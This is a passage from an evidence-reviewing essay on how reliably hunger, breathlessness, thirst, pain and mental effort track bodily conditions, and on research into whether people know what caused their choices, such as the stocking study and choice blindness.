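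Another soup experiment failed to find the effect. In *Effects of eating rate on satiety*, people who ate at different speeds later remembered portions that differed by about 109 ml, a gap similar to one that had produced the effect in earlier work. Yet they did not differ in how satisfied they felt or how much they snacked. They had sucked the soup through a tube from a container they couldn't see, and the researchers guess that they therefore did not trust their memories and relied on their stomachs instead.

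Memory affects eating in less artificial conditions as well. *Cognitive Control of Eating* describes experiments in which people ate lunch in a laboratory and were offered snacks a few hours later. They ate less if they first recalled that day's lunch, but not if they recalled the previous day's. Since the food in their bodies was the same either way, the difference must have come from what they were thinking about.

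Some people can't remember their last meal at all. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Stevenson and Boutelle report that he never complained of hunger when testing sessions ran past mealtimes. For six days, researchers asked him to rate himself before and after meals on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full. His ratings stayed near 50, while all eight people in a comparison group reported feeling fuller after eating. Staff once offered him a second main meal almost immediately after the first, and he ate everything except the salad. Several other patients with damage to the same part of the brain have also eaten one meal after another.

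H.M.'s ratings suggest that he felt neither hungry nor full and ate because there was food in front of him, even if he always thought he had not eaten. Memory loss may not have been the whole cause. Brunstrom and colleagues note that many such patients also have damage in other areas, including the amygdala and the insula. Still, the cases show that a full stomach is not always enough to make a person feel full or refuse more food.

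Even in people with healthy brains, the same change in hunger can correspond to different amounts of food. Stevenson and Boutelle describe a study in which people whose usual diet was high in sugar and saturated fat ate nearly 50% more in the laboratory than people with a healthier diet, yet hunger fell by almost the same amount in both groups. To test whether diet caused this difference, researchers randomly assigned 100 students who normally ate well to five days of either fatty, sugary breakfasts or healthy ones with similar calories. Over the five days, the effect of a test breakfast on hunger shrank in the group eating fatty, sugary breakfasts, relative to the other group. Someone who had learned to judge how much she had eaten by her hunger might therefore misjudge it after a week of different breakfasts.

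### Vitamins and minerals

The hormones and cues described so far respond to energy, the bulk of food, the clock or memory. None of them measures how much iron or vitamin C a person has. Sailors on long voyages used to develop scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, on rations of biscuit and salt meat. The biscuit could satisfy their hunger but not correct the deficiency. Someone with a poor diet may be both hungry and short of vitamins, but a large bowl of white rice would relieve only the hunger.

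Matthen quotes a fellow philosopher, Colin Klein, who says that a drop in various nutrients can cause hunger. Matthen agrees, and adds that other circumstances can cause it too. So a shortage of some nutrients may well contribute to the feeling, but the person couldn't tell from the feeling which nutrient was low, or whether the smell from the kitchen had made her hungry.

Stevenson and Boutelle suggest that someone who craves steak has been reminded of it and is briefly reliving the pleasure of eating it. This explanation is simpler than the common belief that she must need iron. On their account, people should crave foods they remember enjoying, whether or not those foods supply what they lack.

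### A report or a prompt?

Beaulieu and Blundell think hunger expresses a need and evolved to make people replace the energy their bodies use. They accept that surroundings and culture affect when and what people eat, and that people sometimes eat without being hungry. But they regard the underlying drive as biological and independent of culture.

If hunger is simply a desire to eat, as Matthen holds, it does not indicate a need. The body produces the desire whenever a meal would suit its strategy, such as when energy is low, at the usual hour for lunch, or when rich food unexpectedly appears. These occasions share no single fact about the body that hunger could indicate.

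A feeling can be true or false if it reports something, but if it prompts an action, it can only be well or badly timed. Some cars have a light that comes on every 10,000 miles to prompt an oil change. The light does not test the oil, so it is not wrong if the oil is still clean. It works if drivers who change the oil when it comes on keep their engines in good order. On Matthen's view, we should judge hunger the same way, by whether eating when hungry keeps a person well supplied over time.

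Matthen gives a reason why the body would use a prompt for hunger rather than a report. Seeing how a living room is laid out helps a person walk across it, decorate it or describe it to a friend, so it is useful for sight to supply facts that she can combine with whatever she wants. The system behind hunger serves only to get her to eat at the right times. A report would not be enough for that, because she would also need a desire to act on it. Matthen's dog eats when hungry without knowing that food will restore its energy or even that eating will make the hunger go away.

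Matthen holds that hunger moves a person to eat without any further step, and he objects to two rival accounts on this ground. Dennis Stampe treats hunger as an awareness of need, but a person could be aware of a need and not be moved by it. Klein treats hunger as a command from the body, but a command gives someone a reason to act only if she accepts the authority of whoever issues it.

One could reply that hunger does report something after all, namely that this is a good time to eat. Matthen himself says that the function of appetite is to determine when it is right to eat. His answer would be that someone who learned this fact from a dietitian might still have no desire for food, so it must be the desire in hunger that makes people eat. That is persuasive about what makes people eat, but it doesn't rule out a feeling that does both jobs, prompting a person to eat and also representing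 the moment as a good one for eating. (Pain is an obvious candidate for a feeling with two such jobs.)

This dispute matters less than one might expect for someone trying to learn about her body, because a prompt can carry information. A mechanic who knows how the oil light works can infer from it that the car has gone 10,000 miles. Similarly, hunger is evidence of whatever conditions make it more likely, even if it is a prompt rather than a report of those conditions. Over long periods and across many people, they include how much energy the body uses, as Beaulieu and Blundell maintain. On a single afternoon, they also include the time of day and how big she remembers lunch being, and here Matthen's account fits the evidence better.

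The two accounts do differ on the person outside the bakery soon after lunch. Matthen, unlike Beaulieu and Blundell, would call her state hunger, as long as the hormones behind it match those of appetite. But she can't conclude on either account that she is short of energy.

### What a hungry person can infer

The person who has had only coffee since seven can take her hunger at one o'clock as weak evidence that her glucose is lower than it would be after a meal. It isn't evidence that her reserves are low, because she would probably feel much the same if they were large. If she had been unusually hungry for several weeks while losing weight, or since starting a job with heavy physical work, that would be better evidence that she was eating less than her body used, though she would first want to rule out other causes, such as a new medicine. The absence of hunger is not very reassuring either,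 since H.M. did not complain of hunger however long he went without a meal.

A person can infer almost nothing from her hunger about which nutrients she needs. If she suspects she lacks iron, she needs a blood test, whether or not her appetite is normal.

Hunger is a much better guide to when to eat. She can act on it without any theory about her glucose or her fat, though other reasons can outweigh it, as when Matthen is hungry but due at a student's examination. She should trust her hunger less where tempting food is always in sight, because an eating strategy that suited scarcity can lead people to eat more than they use when food is plentiful. If she eats lunch in front of the television and is hungry again at three, she would do well to recall what she ate before deciding on a snack, because people who are distracted during a meal tend to remember it poorly and feel hungrier afterwards.

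## Do other bodily feelings track the conditions they seem to report?

Breathlessness does not track oxygen far more closely than hunger tracks the body's energy, even though a lack of oxygen is more urgent. The brain begins to fail within minutes of losing oxygen, whereas a healthy adult can live for weeks without food, so hunger can track energy loosely without much danger.

### Breathlessness and oxygen

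When someone holds her breath for a minute, her desperate need for air comes mostly from carbon dioxide building up in her blood, though she naturally thinks she is running out of oxygen. *Optimal oxygen administration*, a German article, explains that a rise in carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and that sensors in the brain and the arteries respond by increasing the drive to breathe. How breathless she feels also depends on how hard it is to breathe. Tired breathing muscles and receptors in the lungs and chest wall contribute to the feeling, so a person with stiff lungs can feel breathless even when her blood has normal amounts of oxygen and carbon dioxide.

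People who breathe air with extra carbon dioxide become breathless even when it contains plenty of oxygen. At high altitude, oxygen falls without a rise in carbon dioxide. At 5,500 metres the air pressure is about half that at sea level, so each breath brings in about half as much oxygen. The body has sensors for low oxygen, but they respond strongly only after the level has fallen a long way. The extra breathing they cause also clears carbon dioxide from the blood, which weakens the drive to breathe. A pilot whose cabin slowly loses pressure may therefore feel well, even cheerful, while her thinking deteriorates. Air crews practise in low-pressure chambers to learn other warning signs, such as tingling fingers.

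Doctors met the same separation during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some patients had very little oxygen in their blood but no obvious trouble breathing. *The pathophysiology of ‘happy’ hypoxemia in COVID-19* cites a study of 1,099 patients in hospital, of whom only 18.7 per cent reported breathlessness although 41 per cent needed extra oxygen. Even if every breathless patient was among those who needed oxygen, more than a fifth of all the patients needed it without reporting breathlessness. (The true gap would be smaller if some became breathless only after the researchers had recorded their symptoms.)

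Some doctors suspected that the virus had invaded the brain. Akoumianaki, Vaporidi and colleagues (2021), in *Happy or Silent Hypoxia in COVID-19*, reply that there is no good evidence for this. They add that other lung diseases can also lower oxygen without causing breathlessness. Ora, Rogliani and colleagues (2021), in *Happy hypoxemia, or blunted ventilation?*, think that patients in the early stages were still compensating for the low oxygen, so their drive to breathe had not risen, and see no evidence that breathlessness was missing in the advanced stages. The virus may have some effect of its own, and *COVID-19 and silent hypoxemia in a minimal closed-loop model* describes the mechanism as poorly understood. On any of these explanations, a patient could not conclude from breathing comfortably that she had enough oxygen.

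Breathlessness is a good guide to oxygen when carbon dioxide rises as oxygen falls, as when the airway is blocked. It is a poor guide at altitude, in early pneumonia, and after fast, deep breathing, which removes carbon dioxide but adds little oxygen. Swimmers who breathe this way before a long dive can faint underwater before they feel an urgent need to breathe. Doctors check oxygen with a clip on the finger, but it can also be inaccurate. *Pulmonary surfactant and COVID-19* reports one critic's view that inaccurate readings made some patients' oxygen look lower than it was, but treats this as a minority opinion.

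### Thirst that ends early

Thirst, which seems to report a shortage of water, begins when the blood becomes too concentrated or its volume falls, but it ends too soon to be a measurement of either. A thirsty animal stops drinking tens of minutes before the water has diluted its blood, yet it drinks about the right amount.

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, found out how mice manage this by recording neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain region that monitors the blood. The neurons were very active after the mice had gone a night without water. Their activity started to fall at the first lick and dropped within a minute, and the mice stopped drinking just as it returned to its usual level. Five minutes after the mice got water, their blood was still as concentrated as before.

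Drinking depends on these neurons. When the researchers silenced them with light, dehydrated mice did not drink, even though nothing had restored their blood to normal. The mice began drinking avidly about two minutes after the light went off.

Zimmerman and colleagues then looked for the signal that quietens the neurons. Neither the sight of water nor hundreds of licks at an empty bottle had any effect, although the sight of food does quieten the AgRP neurons involved in hunger. Very salty water, which makes dehydration worse, at first lowered the activity just as fresh water did, but the activity climbed again after about a minute. The brain therefore seems to get an immediate signal that liquid is coming in and a slower one about how salty it is. Cold water lowered the activity more per lick than warm water, and a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth lowered it too.

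Eating had the opposite effect. When hungry mice received food without water, the thirst neurons became more active from the start of the meal, and their activity stopped rising before the food had made the blood more concentrated. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the mice drank much less with their meals but ate as much as usual.

Zimmerman and colleagues point out that people say cold drinks quench thirst better and that sucking ice chips relieves it quickly. If human thirst works as it does in mice, this relief reflects a prediction that the blood will soon be more dilute, and a few ice chips contain too little water to dilute it as predicted. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) reports that the brain also adjusts its release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, in anticipation, before eating or drinking has changed the blood.

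For a healthy person who has had nothing to drink for several hours, thirst is good evidence that she needs water. If the thirst disappears just after she drinks, enough water is usually on the way, but she can't infer much about her blood at that moment. She also can't tell from thirst what kind of shortage she has. In the mouse experiments, the same neurons responded to concentrated salt, a loss of blood volume and a fall in blood pressure. Someone who has lost a lot of blood may be thirsty, but water alone won't replace what she has lost. Older people often feel less thirst than their dehydration warrants, so for them the absence of thirst is weaker evidence that they have enough water.

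### Pain without damage, and damage without pain

A person whose back hurts will often assume that something in it is damaged, and a scan may seem to prove her right. The proof is weaker than it looks, because the same damage is common in people who feel fine. Brinjikji, Luetmer and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Literature Review of Imaging Features of Spinal Degeneration in Asymptomatic Populations*, combined 33 studies of 3,110 people with no back pain. They estimated how many people at each age had various changes in their discs, the cushions between the bones of the spine:

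| Age | Disc degeneration | Disc bulge | Disc protrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| 30 | 52% | 40% | 31% |
| 40 | 68% | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 60 | 88% | 69% | 38% |
| 70 | 93% | 77% | 40% |
| 80 | 96% | 84% | 43% |

A fifty-year-old with back pain who concludes that her discs have degenerated is probably right, but 80% of fifty-year-olds without back pain also have degenerated discs. Even if every fifty-year-old with back pain had them, they would be only 1.25 times as common among people with pain as among people without it. Finding that her discs have degenerated therefore does little to show that they are causing her pain.

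Discs could still cause some back pain despite these figures. Many of the people scanned were volunteers, and the review did not separate mild changes from severe ones, so those without pain may have had milder changes. Brinjikji and colleagues also mention a study of 554 young adults in which herniated discs were associated with more severe back pain. The damage most people have by fifty is weak evidence that a disc is causing their pain, but rarer or more severe damage could be much better evidence.

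Pain can also occur where nobody can find damage. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* gives fibromyalgia and chronic migraine as examples, and adds that pain sometimes continues after an injury has healed. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) allowed for such cases when it revised its definition in 2020. It defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or ...", so a person with no damage can be in pain if her experience is like the kind that goes with damage. IASP also distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, and warns that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

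In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the definition ties pain to damage but also allows pain without damage. They would define pain as an unpleasant experience associated with nociception, which they broaden to include the immune system's part in it, and would leave it to clinicians to decide whether nociception is present. Everyone in pain would then have nociception, but a patient could no longer tell just from how she feels that she is in pain. Reserving the word "hunger" for a biological drive has the same drawback.

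Cohen and colleagues also make the factual claim that nobody has convincingly shown pain without nociception. If they are right, pain is good evidence that the body's system for detecting harm is active. But this system can become oversensitive and respond to a light touch on healthy skin, so its activity doesn't show whether anything is damaged.

Pain also often comes before any damage. A finger bent backwards hurts well before a ligament tears, and a person usually lets go of a hot pan in time to avoid a serious burn. Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk (2018), in *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, proposed defining pain by a person's apprehension of a threat to her bodily or existential integrity. Threat fits these examples better than damage does, although "existential" makes the definition very broad.

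Sudden pain is a good guide to injury when it follows a fall, is felt where the person hit the ground and gets worse when she presses there. Pain that has lasted for years is a much poorer guide to the current condition of the tissue. Lack of pain can also mislead, because a person whose diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet may walk on an open wound without noticing.

### Mental effort and the missing fuel

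After hours of difficult work, people say that they have no mental energy left. The psychologist Roy Baumeister built a theory on this idea. He proposed that self-control uses up a limited resource, so resisting one temptation leaves a person less able to resist the next, an effect he called "ego depletion". Supporters later identified the resource as glucose, the brain's main fuel, and reported in 2007 that acts of self-control lowered blood glucose and that a sugary drink restored performance.

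There were reasons to doubt that hard thinking was using up the brain's fuel. The brain uses a lot of energy at rest, and a few minutes of hard thinking add little to the total. Some experimenters also reported that people did better after rinsing their mouths with a sugary drink and spitting it out, which would supply almost no fuel. If that result is sound, sugar in the mouth affects effort somewhat as cold metal affects thirst, by triggering a signal without supplying what normally comes with it.

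Researchers then began to doubt whether the depletion effect itself was real. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their own analysis of the published experiments had found a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.62, the difference between the depleted and undepleted groups in standard deviations). When other researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish small studies only when they find an effect, the estimate fell almost to zero.

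Hagger, Chatzisarantis and many colleagues tested whether a hard task depletes self-control by running the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Participants did an easy or a hard task involving the letter "e", then a task in which some of the cues conflicted (Drummond and Philipp, 2017, *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*). If the hard task had depleted self-control, those who did it should have been slower and more erratic when the cues conflicted. The difference was tiny (*d* = 0.04), and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

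One objection to the replication was that its hard task was not depleting enough. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that in Baumeister's version, people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to break the habit. The replication left out the habit-forming step. *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect* found a medium-sized effect when it included only experiments whose tasks seemed reliably depleting, but its author chose this restriction after the main analysis and presents the result as tentative.

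Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister on the theory, and her colleagues published a larger test in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures. The effect was again close to zero (*d* = 0.06). The results were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the modest effect the researchers had specified in advance, which is moderate evidence against depletion. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect was larger in people who reported more fatigue, so reported fatigue may partly track performance even if the average effect is negligible.

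These results count against the claim that a short period of self-control makes people noticeably worse at the next task, and therefore against the idea that self-control depends on a fuel that such a period could use up. They don't imply that people are wrong to say they feel tired.

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed instead that mental effort measures what a person gives up by continuing a task. As *Feeling the force* explains, a hard task uses abilities that she could use for something else, if only daydreaming, and the feeling of effort motivates her to switch. This would explain why a textbook can exhaust a bored student who then plays a complicated game all evening. It is harder for the theory to explain why a surgeon in an emergency, who has nothing better to do with her attention, may still find the operation a great effort. A defender could say that rest always has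 some value, though this makes the theory harder to test. *When do we experience effort?*, published in January 2026, rejects all accounts that treat effort as a signal of costs.

The feeling of effort could still have a metabolic cause other than a lack of fuel. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people hard mental tasks and 16 people easier ones for just over six hours. By the end of the day, those with the hard tasks had more glutamate, a substance that neurons use to send signals, in a part of the frontal cortex that helps control thought and action. They had also shifted towards choices that took little effort or brought quick rewards. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that glutamate builds up during hard work and makes this region harder to keep using.

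The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The scanner measured the total glutamate in a piece of tissue, but the hypothesis concerns glutamate outside the cells, where too much may be toxic. Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, therefore asks how well the hypothesis fits what is known about the balance of glutamate inside and outside cells. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, a study from 2025, found that people with more lactate and aspartate in a nearby region were more averse to mental effort. Willingness to make a large effort was highest at middling levels of glutamate, so it doesn't simply fall as glutamate rises. A review from September 2026, *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, focuses instead on the balance of ions around brain cells.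 It also notes that frontal activity can increase during a long task before performance gets worse, so normal performance doesn't rule out a change in the brain.

The feeling of effort is a fairly good guide to which of two tasks demands more concentration, and after a long day or a bad night it is a good reason to take a break. It is a poor guide to whether a person *could* continue, because a larger reward may keep her going. She can infer almost nothing about her blood sugar from it, so someone with diabetes who suddenly can't concentrate should measure their blood sugar.

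### Why feelings and conditions come apart

The body uses carbon dioxide as a proxy for oxygen. A person who uses more oxygen also produces more carbon dioxide, so in ordinary air, breathing enough to remove the carbon dioxide usually brings in enough oxygen. Carbon dioxide is also the more sensitive signal, because a small rise quickly makes the blood more acidic, whereas the blood stays nearly full of oxygen until the supply has dropped considerably. The proxy fails when something breaks the link between the two gases, such as high altitude or pneumonia. A person can't feel that this has happened and has to know it some other way.

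Thirst often doesn't match the present state of the blood because it changes in anticipation of what food or water will do, much as hunger can arrive at the usual hour for lunch before the body is short of food. Such feelings are reliable as long as events follow their usual course. Thirst neurons respond to salty water and cold metal as they would to a drink, because both resemble one at first, but neither has a drink's usual effects.

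Pain needs a safety margin because missing an injury is worse than a false alarm. Suppose a burn is 100 times as bad as dropping a harmless pan. A person then does best to let go whenever the chance of a burn is above 1 per cent. If she felt pain when the chance was exactly 1 per cent, 99 out of 100 such pains would come from pans that would not have burned her, even though her pain was working perfectly. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the "smoke detector principle". Mental effort may have a safety margin too. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (Christie and Schrater, 2015) models a brain that budgets its energy in advance, so that thinking feels effortful while there is still energy left.

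Even an accurate feeling may have several causes. Each additional cause makes the feeling more common when the suspected condition is absent, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Thirst may feel the same after a long run as after a bag of crisps, but a person who remembers what she just did can tell whether she has probably lost water or eaten too much salt.

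## Do people know what made them choose?

The woman who ordered the large pizza said she did so because she was very hungry. To check her explanation, a psychologist would have to change one possible cause at a time, such as her hunger, the price or the layout of the menu, and see what she and others ordered. Psychologists who ran experiments of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s found that people often left out a cause that had made a difference and confidently named others. More recent experiments, with better ways of working out how a person chooses, suggest that people know more about their choices than those results implied.

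### Explanations that anyone could give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On their view, people know the products of their thinking, such as an opinion of a film or the answer to a puzzle, but when asked how they reached them, they look for a plausible cause, using commonly shared theories about why people do things.

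Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect he asked himself why people enjoy parties and quickly checked that his worst enemies were not there. His answer may well be true, but a friend who wasn't at the party could have guessed it.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. In a 1978 paper, they reported that the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the votes, from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, often with a worried glance suggesting they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

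It is unclear why position had this effect. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look along the row from the left and wait to choose until they have seen everything. But *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists many studies, including some of pens, chairs and chewing gum, in which people preferred something in the middle, so shoppers don't always favour the right.

People also named causes that had made no difference. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, and they found the passage just as moving as the others did. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had added to the emotional impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have.

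If the readers were only guessing, outsiders should guess as well as they did. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

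The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem clever. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects, and the observers made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is not evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

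This is a sensible standard, but the experiment applied it crudely. Each correlation rests on only five facts, averaged over all the readers. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader knew which way it had affected them. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the results would not show that the readers knew.

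A tie between readers and observers also doesn't show that they reached their answers in the same way. A woman who remembers locking her front door and a neighbour who knows she always locks it will both say that she locked it. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) recounts that the psychologist Peter White thought the original thesis was untestable, partly because nobody could assume a simple relation between having introspective access and giving accurate reports.

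Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so we can't use their experiments to estimate how often people are wrong about everyday choices. They add that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the people were at reporting it.

### What did the shoppers get wrong?

One objection is that the shoppers might have known what was guiding them while they chose, but lost track of it by the time the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson reply that they usually asked their questions within seconds or minutes, but they accept that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them mid-choice or warned them to watch their own thinking. So the stocking study doesn't show that people lack access to what is guiding a choice while they are making it. Psychologists who ask people to think aloud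 avoid some of the delay. The study is still relevant to ordinary life, where people usually ask "Why did you buy that?" afterwards.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused introspection with retrospection, and the process of deciding with the causes of that process. Suppose a shopper feels each pair in turn and picks the last one because it seems softest. If it seemed softest because it came last, its position was a cause of her decision process but not a step in it. She could have observed every step perfectly and still not known that position affected her choice.

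That seems a fair defence of her introspection, but not of her explanation. She may be right that the last pair seemed softest, but if she says she chose it because it *was* softest, she is wrong, since the pairs were identical. A shop manager who wants to sell more stockings needs to know about the position effect, which the shopper can't tell him about.

A further objection is that a cause can influence a group without influencing everyone in it. If position had made no difference, shoppers would have chosen one of the two pairs on the right about half the time, but they did so 71 per cent of the time. Ignoring chance variation, position must therefore have changed the choices of at least 21 per cent of the shoppers, or about eleven people. It may have changed many more, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. Almost everyone denied being influenced, so most of those eleven were presumably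 wrong, but many of the other forty-one could have been right.

In a word-association experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. On average, learning such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. About half of those who gave an expected answer would therefore have given it anyway. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it might have been right, but neither he nor the experimenters could tell whether the words had influenced him.

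Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factors they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so people could have been right that something else mattered more. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

An older experiment they describe is harder to explain away. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging, but most people could not find it. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Because they had been stuck until then, the hint probably made the difference for most of them. Yet fewer than a third mentioned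 it, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was no help. All of them said that the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Confabulation is easiest to establish when the experimenter knows that a particular person's explanation is false. Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak. Each half sees mainly the opposite side of the visual field, so a researcher can briefly show a picture to only one half.

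In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel went with the snow, but the half of his brain that was speaking had not seen it, and he gave a reason instead of saying that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel.

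Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of whatever a person does, and that it works the same way in healthy people. The patient's answer is good evidence that someone can invent a reason without noticing, but much weaker evidence about healthy people. Surgery had separated the part of his brain that answered the question from the part that had seen the snow. A healthy person's brain has no such gap, so she may have the information he lacked, at least for some of her choices.

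Johansson and colleagues found a way to get healthy people to give false explanations for their choices. In a 2005 experiment, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. On a few of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, including those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. The researchers named this effect "choice blindness".

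A later experiment gave similar results. Eighty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each pair. Each person explained six of their choices, three of them after the researchers had swapped the photographs. People noticed 27.5 per cent of the 240 swaps.

People who missed the swap had a lapse of memory or attention, which doesn't by itself show that they had no idea why they preferred a face. Their explanations are better evidence. In the 2005 experiment, one man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any, so earrings couldn't have caused his choice. An answer like "nice eyes" is ambiguous, because the person might have been describing the photograph in her hand or might have liked the eyes in both.

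Johansson and colleagues compared people's explanations of choices they had made with their explanations of choices they had not made. In the 2005 experiment, independent raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the two kinds of explanation were. In the later experiment, the researchers used word counts and software that measures similarity of meaning to compare 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, and found very few differences.

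The comparison shows that, at least in this task, a fluent, detailed and confident explanation is not much more likely to be true than a hesitant one. A listener can't use the quality of an explanation to tell whether the person knows her reasons, and apparently the speaker can't either. But a false explanation can resemble a true one, as a forged banknote can resemble a genuine one, so the resemblance doesn't show that people also make up the reasons for their real choices.

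In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the faces to test whether people could do better with help. For some of the choices, an interviewer guided the person through a detailed description of how she had chosen. After these interviews, people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The researchers concluded that people are normally unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right guidance.

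The result shows that choice blindness depends heavily on how researchers ask their questions. It is less clear that the interview revealed anyone's reasons. Someone who spends time describing how she looked at a face will remember the face better, and remembering it is enough to catch the swap. She could do this even if everything she said about her reasons was wrong. To test the reasons themselves, researchers would need an independent measure of what had influenced her. (The value of training people to introspect raises the same problem.)

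### Interpreting oneself

If people often work out their reasons from the evidence available, perhaps they always do. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a version of this view. He argues that people learn about their own judgements and decisions with the same ability they use to infer other people's thoughts from what they say and do. On his account, people have no separate faculty for observing their own judgements and decisions directly.

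A person has more evidence about herself than about anyone else, because she is aware of her own feelings, mental images and silent speech. If the words "I'll have the large one" run through her mind, she takes them as a sign that she has decided, much as she would conclude that a friend had decided if he said them aloud. Carruthers thinks that she normally interprets the words so quickly that she isn't aware of doing it, so it seems to her that she simply knows what she has decided.

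Carruthers's account explains why people who confabulate don't notice anything odd. On this account, the patient who chose the shovel was doing what everyone does all the time, but with misleading evidence. Critics such as the philosopher Alvin Goldman reply that people may know some of their mental states directly and turn to interpretation only when direct knowledge is missing. Since both accounts allow for confabulation, more examples of it won't decide between them. Carruthers can point out that people tend to be wrong about themselves when an observer would also be misled, as he would expect. But experimenters deliberately look for such cases, so the pattern may partly reflect their choice of experiments.

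Whichever account is right, people seem to trust their own introspection more than they should. The psychologist Emily Pronin calls this the "introspection illusion". People treat their own introspections as strong evidence about themselves but give little weight to other people's, even when researchers show them detailed reports of what those people were thinking.

This affects how people judge whether they are biased. Suppose a manager who wonders whether she favours men when hiring searches her memory for a prejudiced thought, finds none and concludes that she was fair. But she judges a colleague by whom he has hired. If bias usually works without producing prejudiced thoughts, she would find none whether or not she was biased. Her search would then provide almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and her own hiring record would be a better guide.

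But some extra trust in one's own introspection could be justified if people know things about their choices that a well-informed observer doesn't.

### One hundred choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this so far, with five studies of 723 people who made choices and 421 observers. The researchers measured how each chooser had decided and compared this with what that person reported, so they did not rely on group averages.

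In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, and the third used real films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as the size of the home, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. In the film study, they later had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked, so their choices had a real consequence.

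The researchers then fitted computational models to the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight, which says how much she cares about it, and calculates the value of home A as

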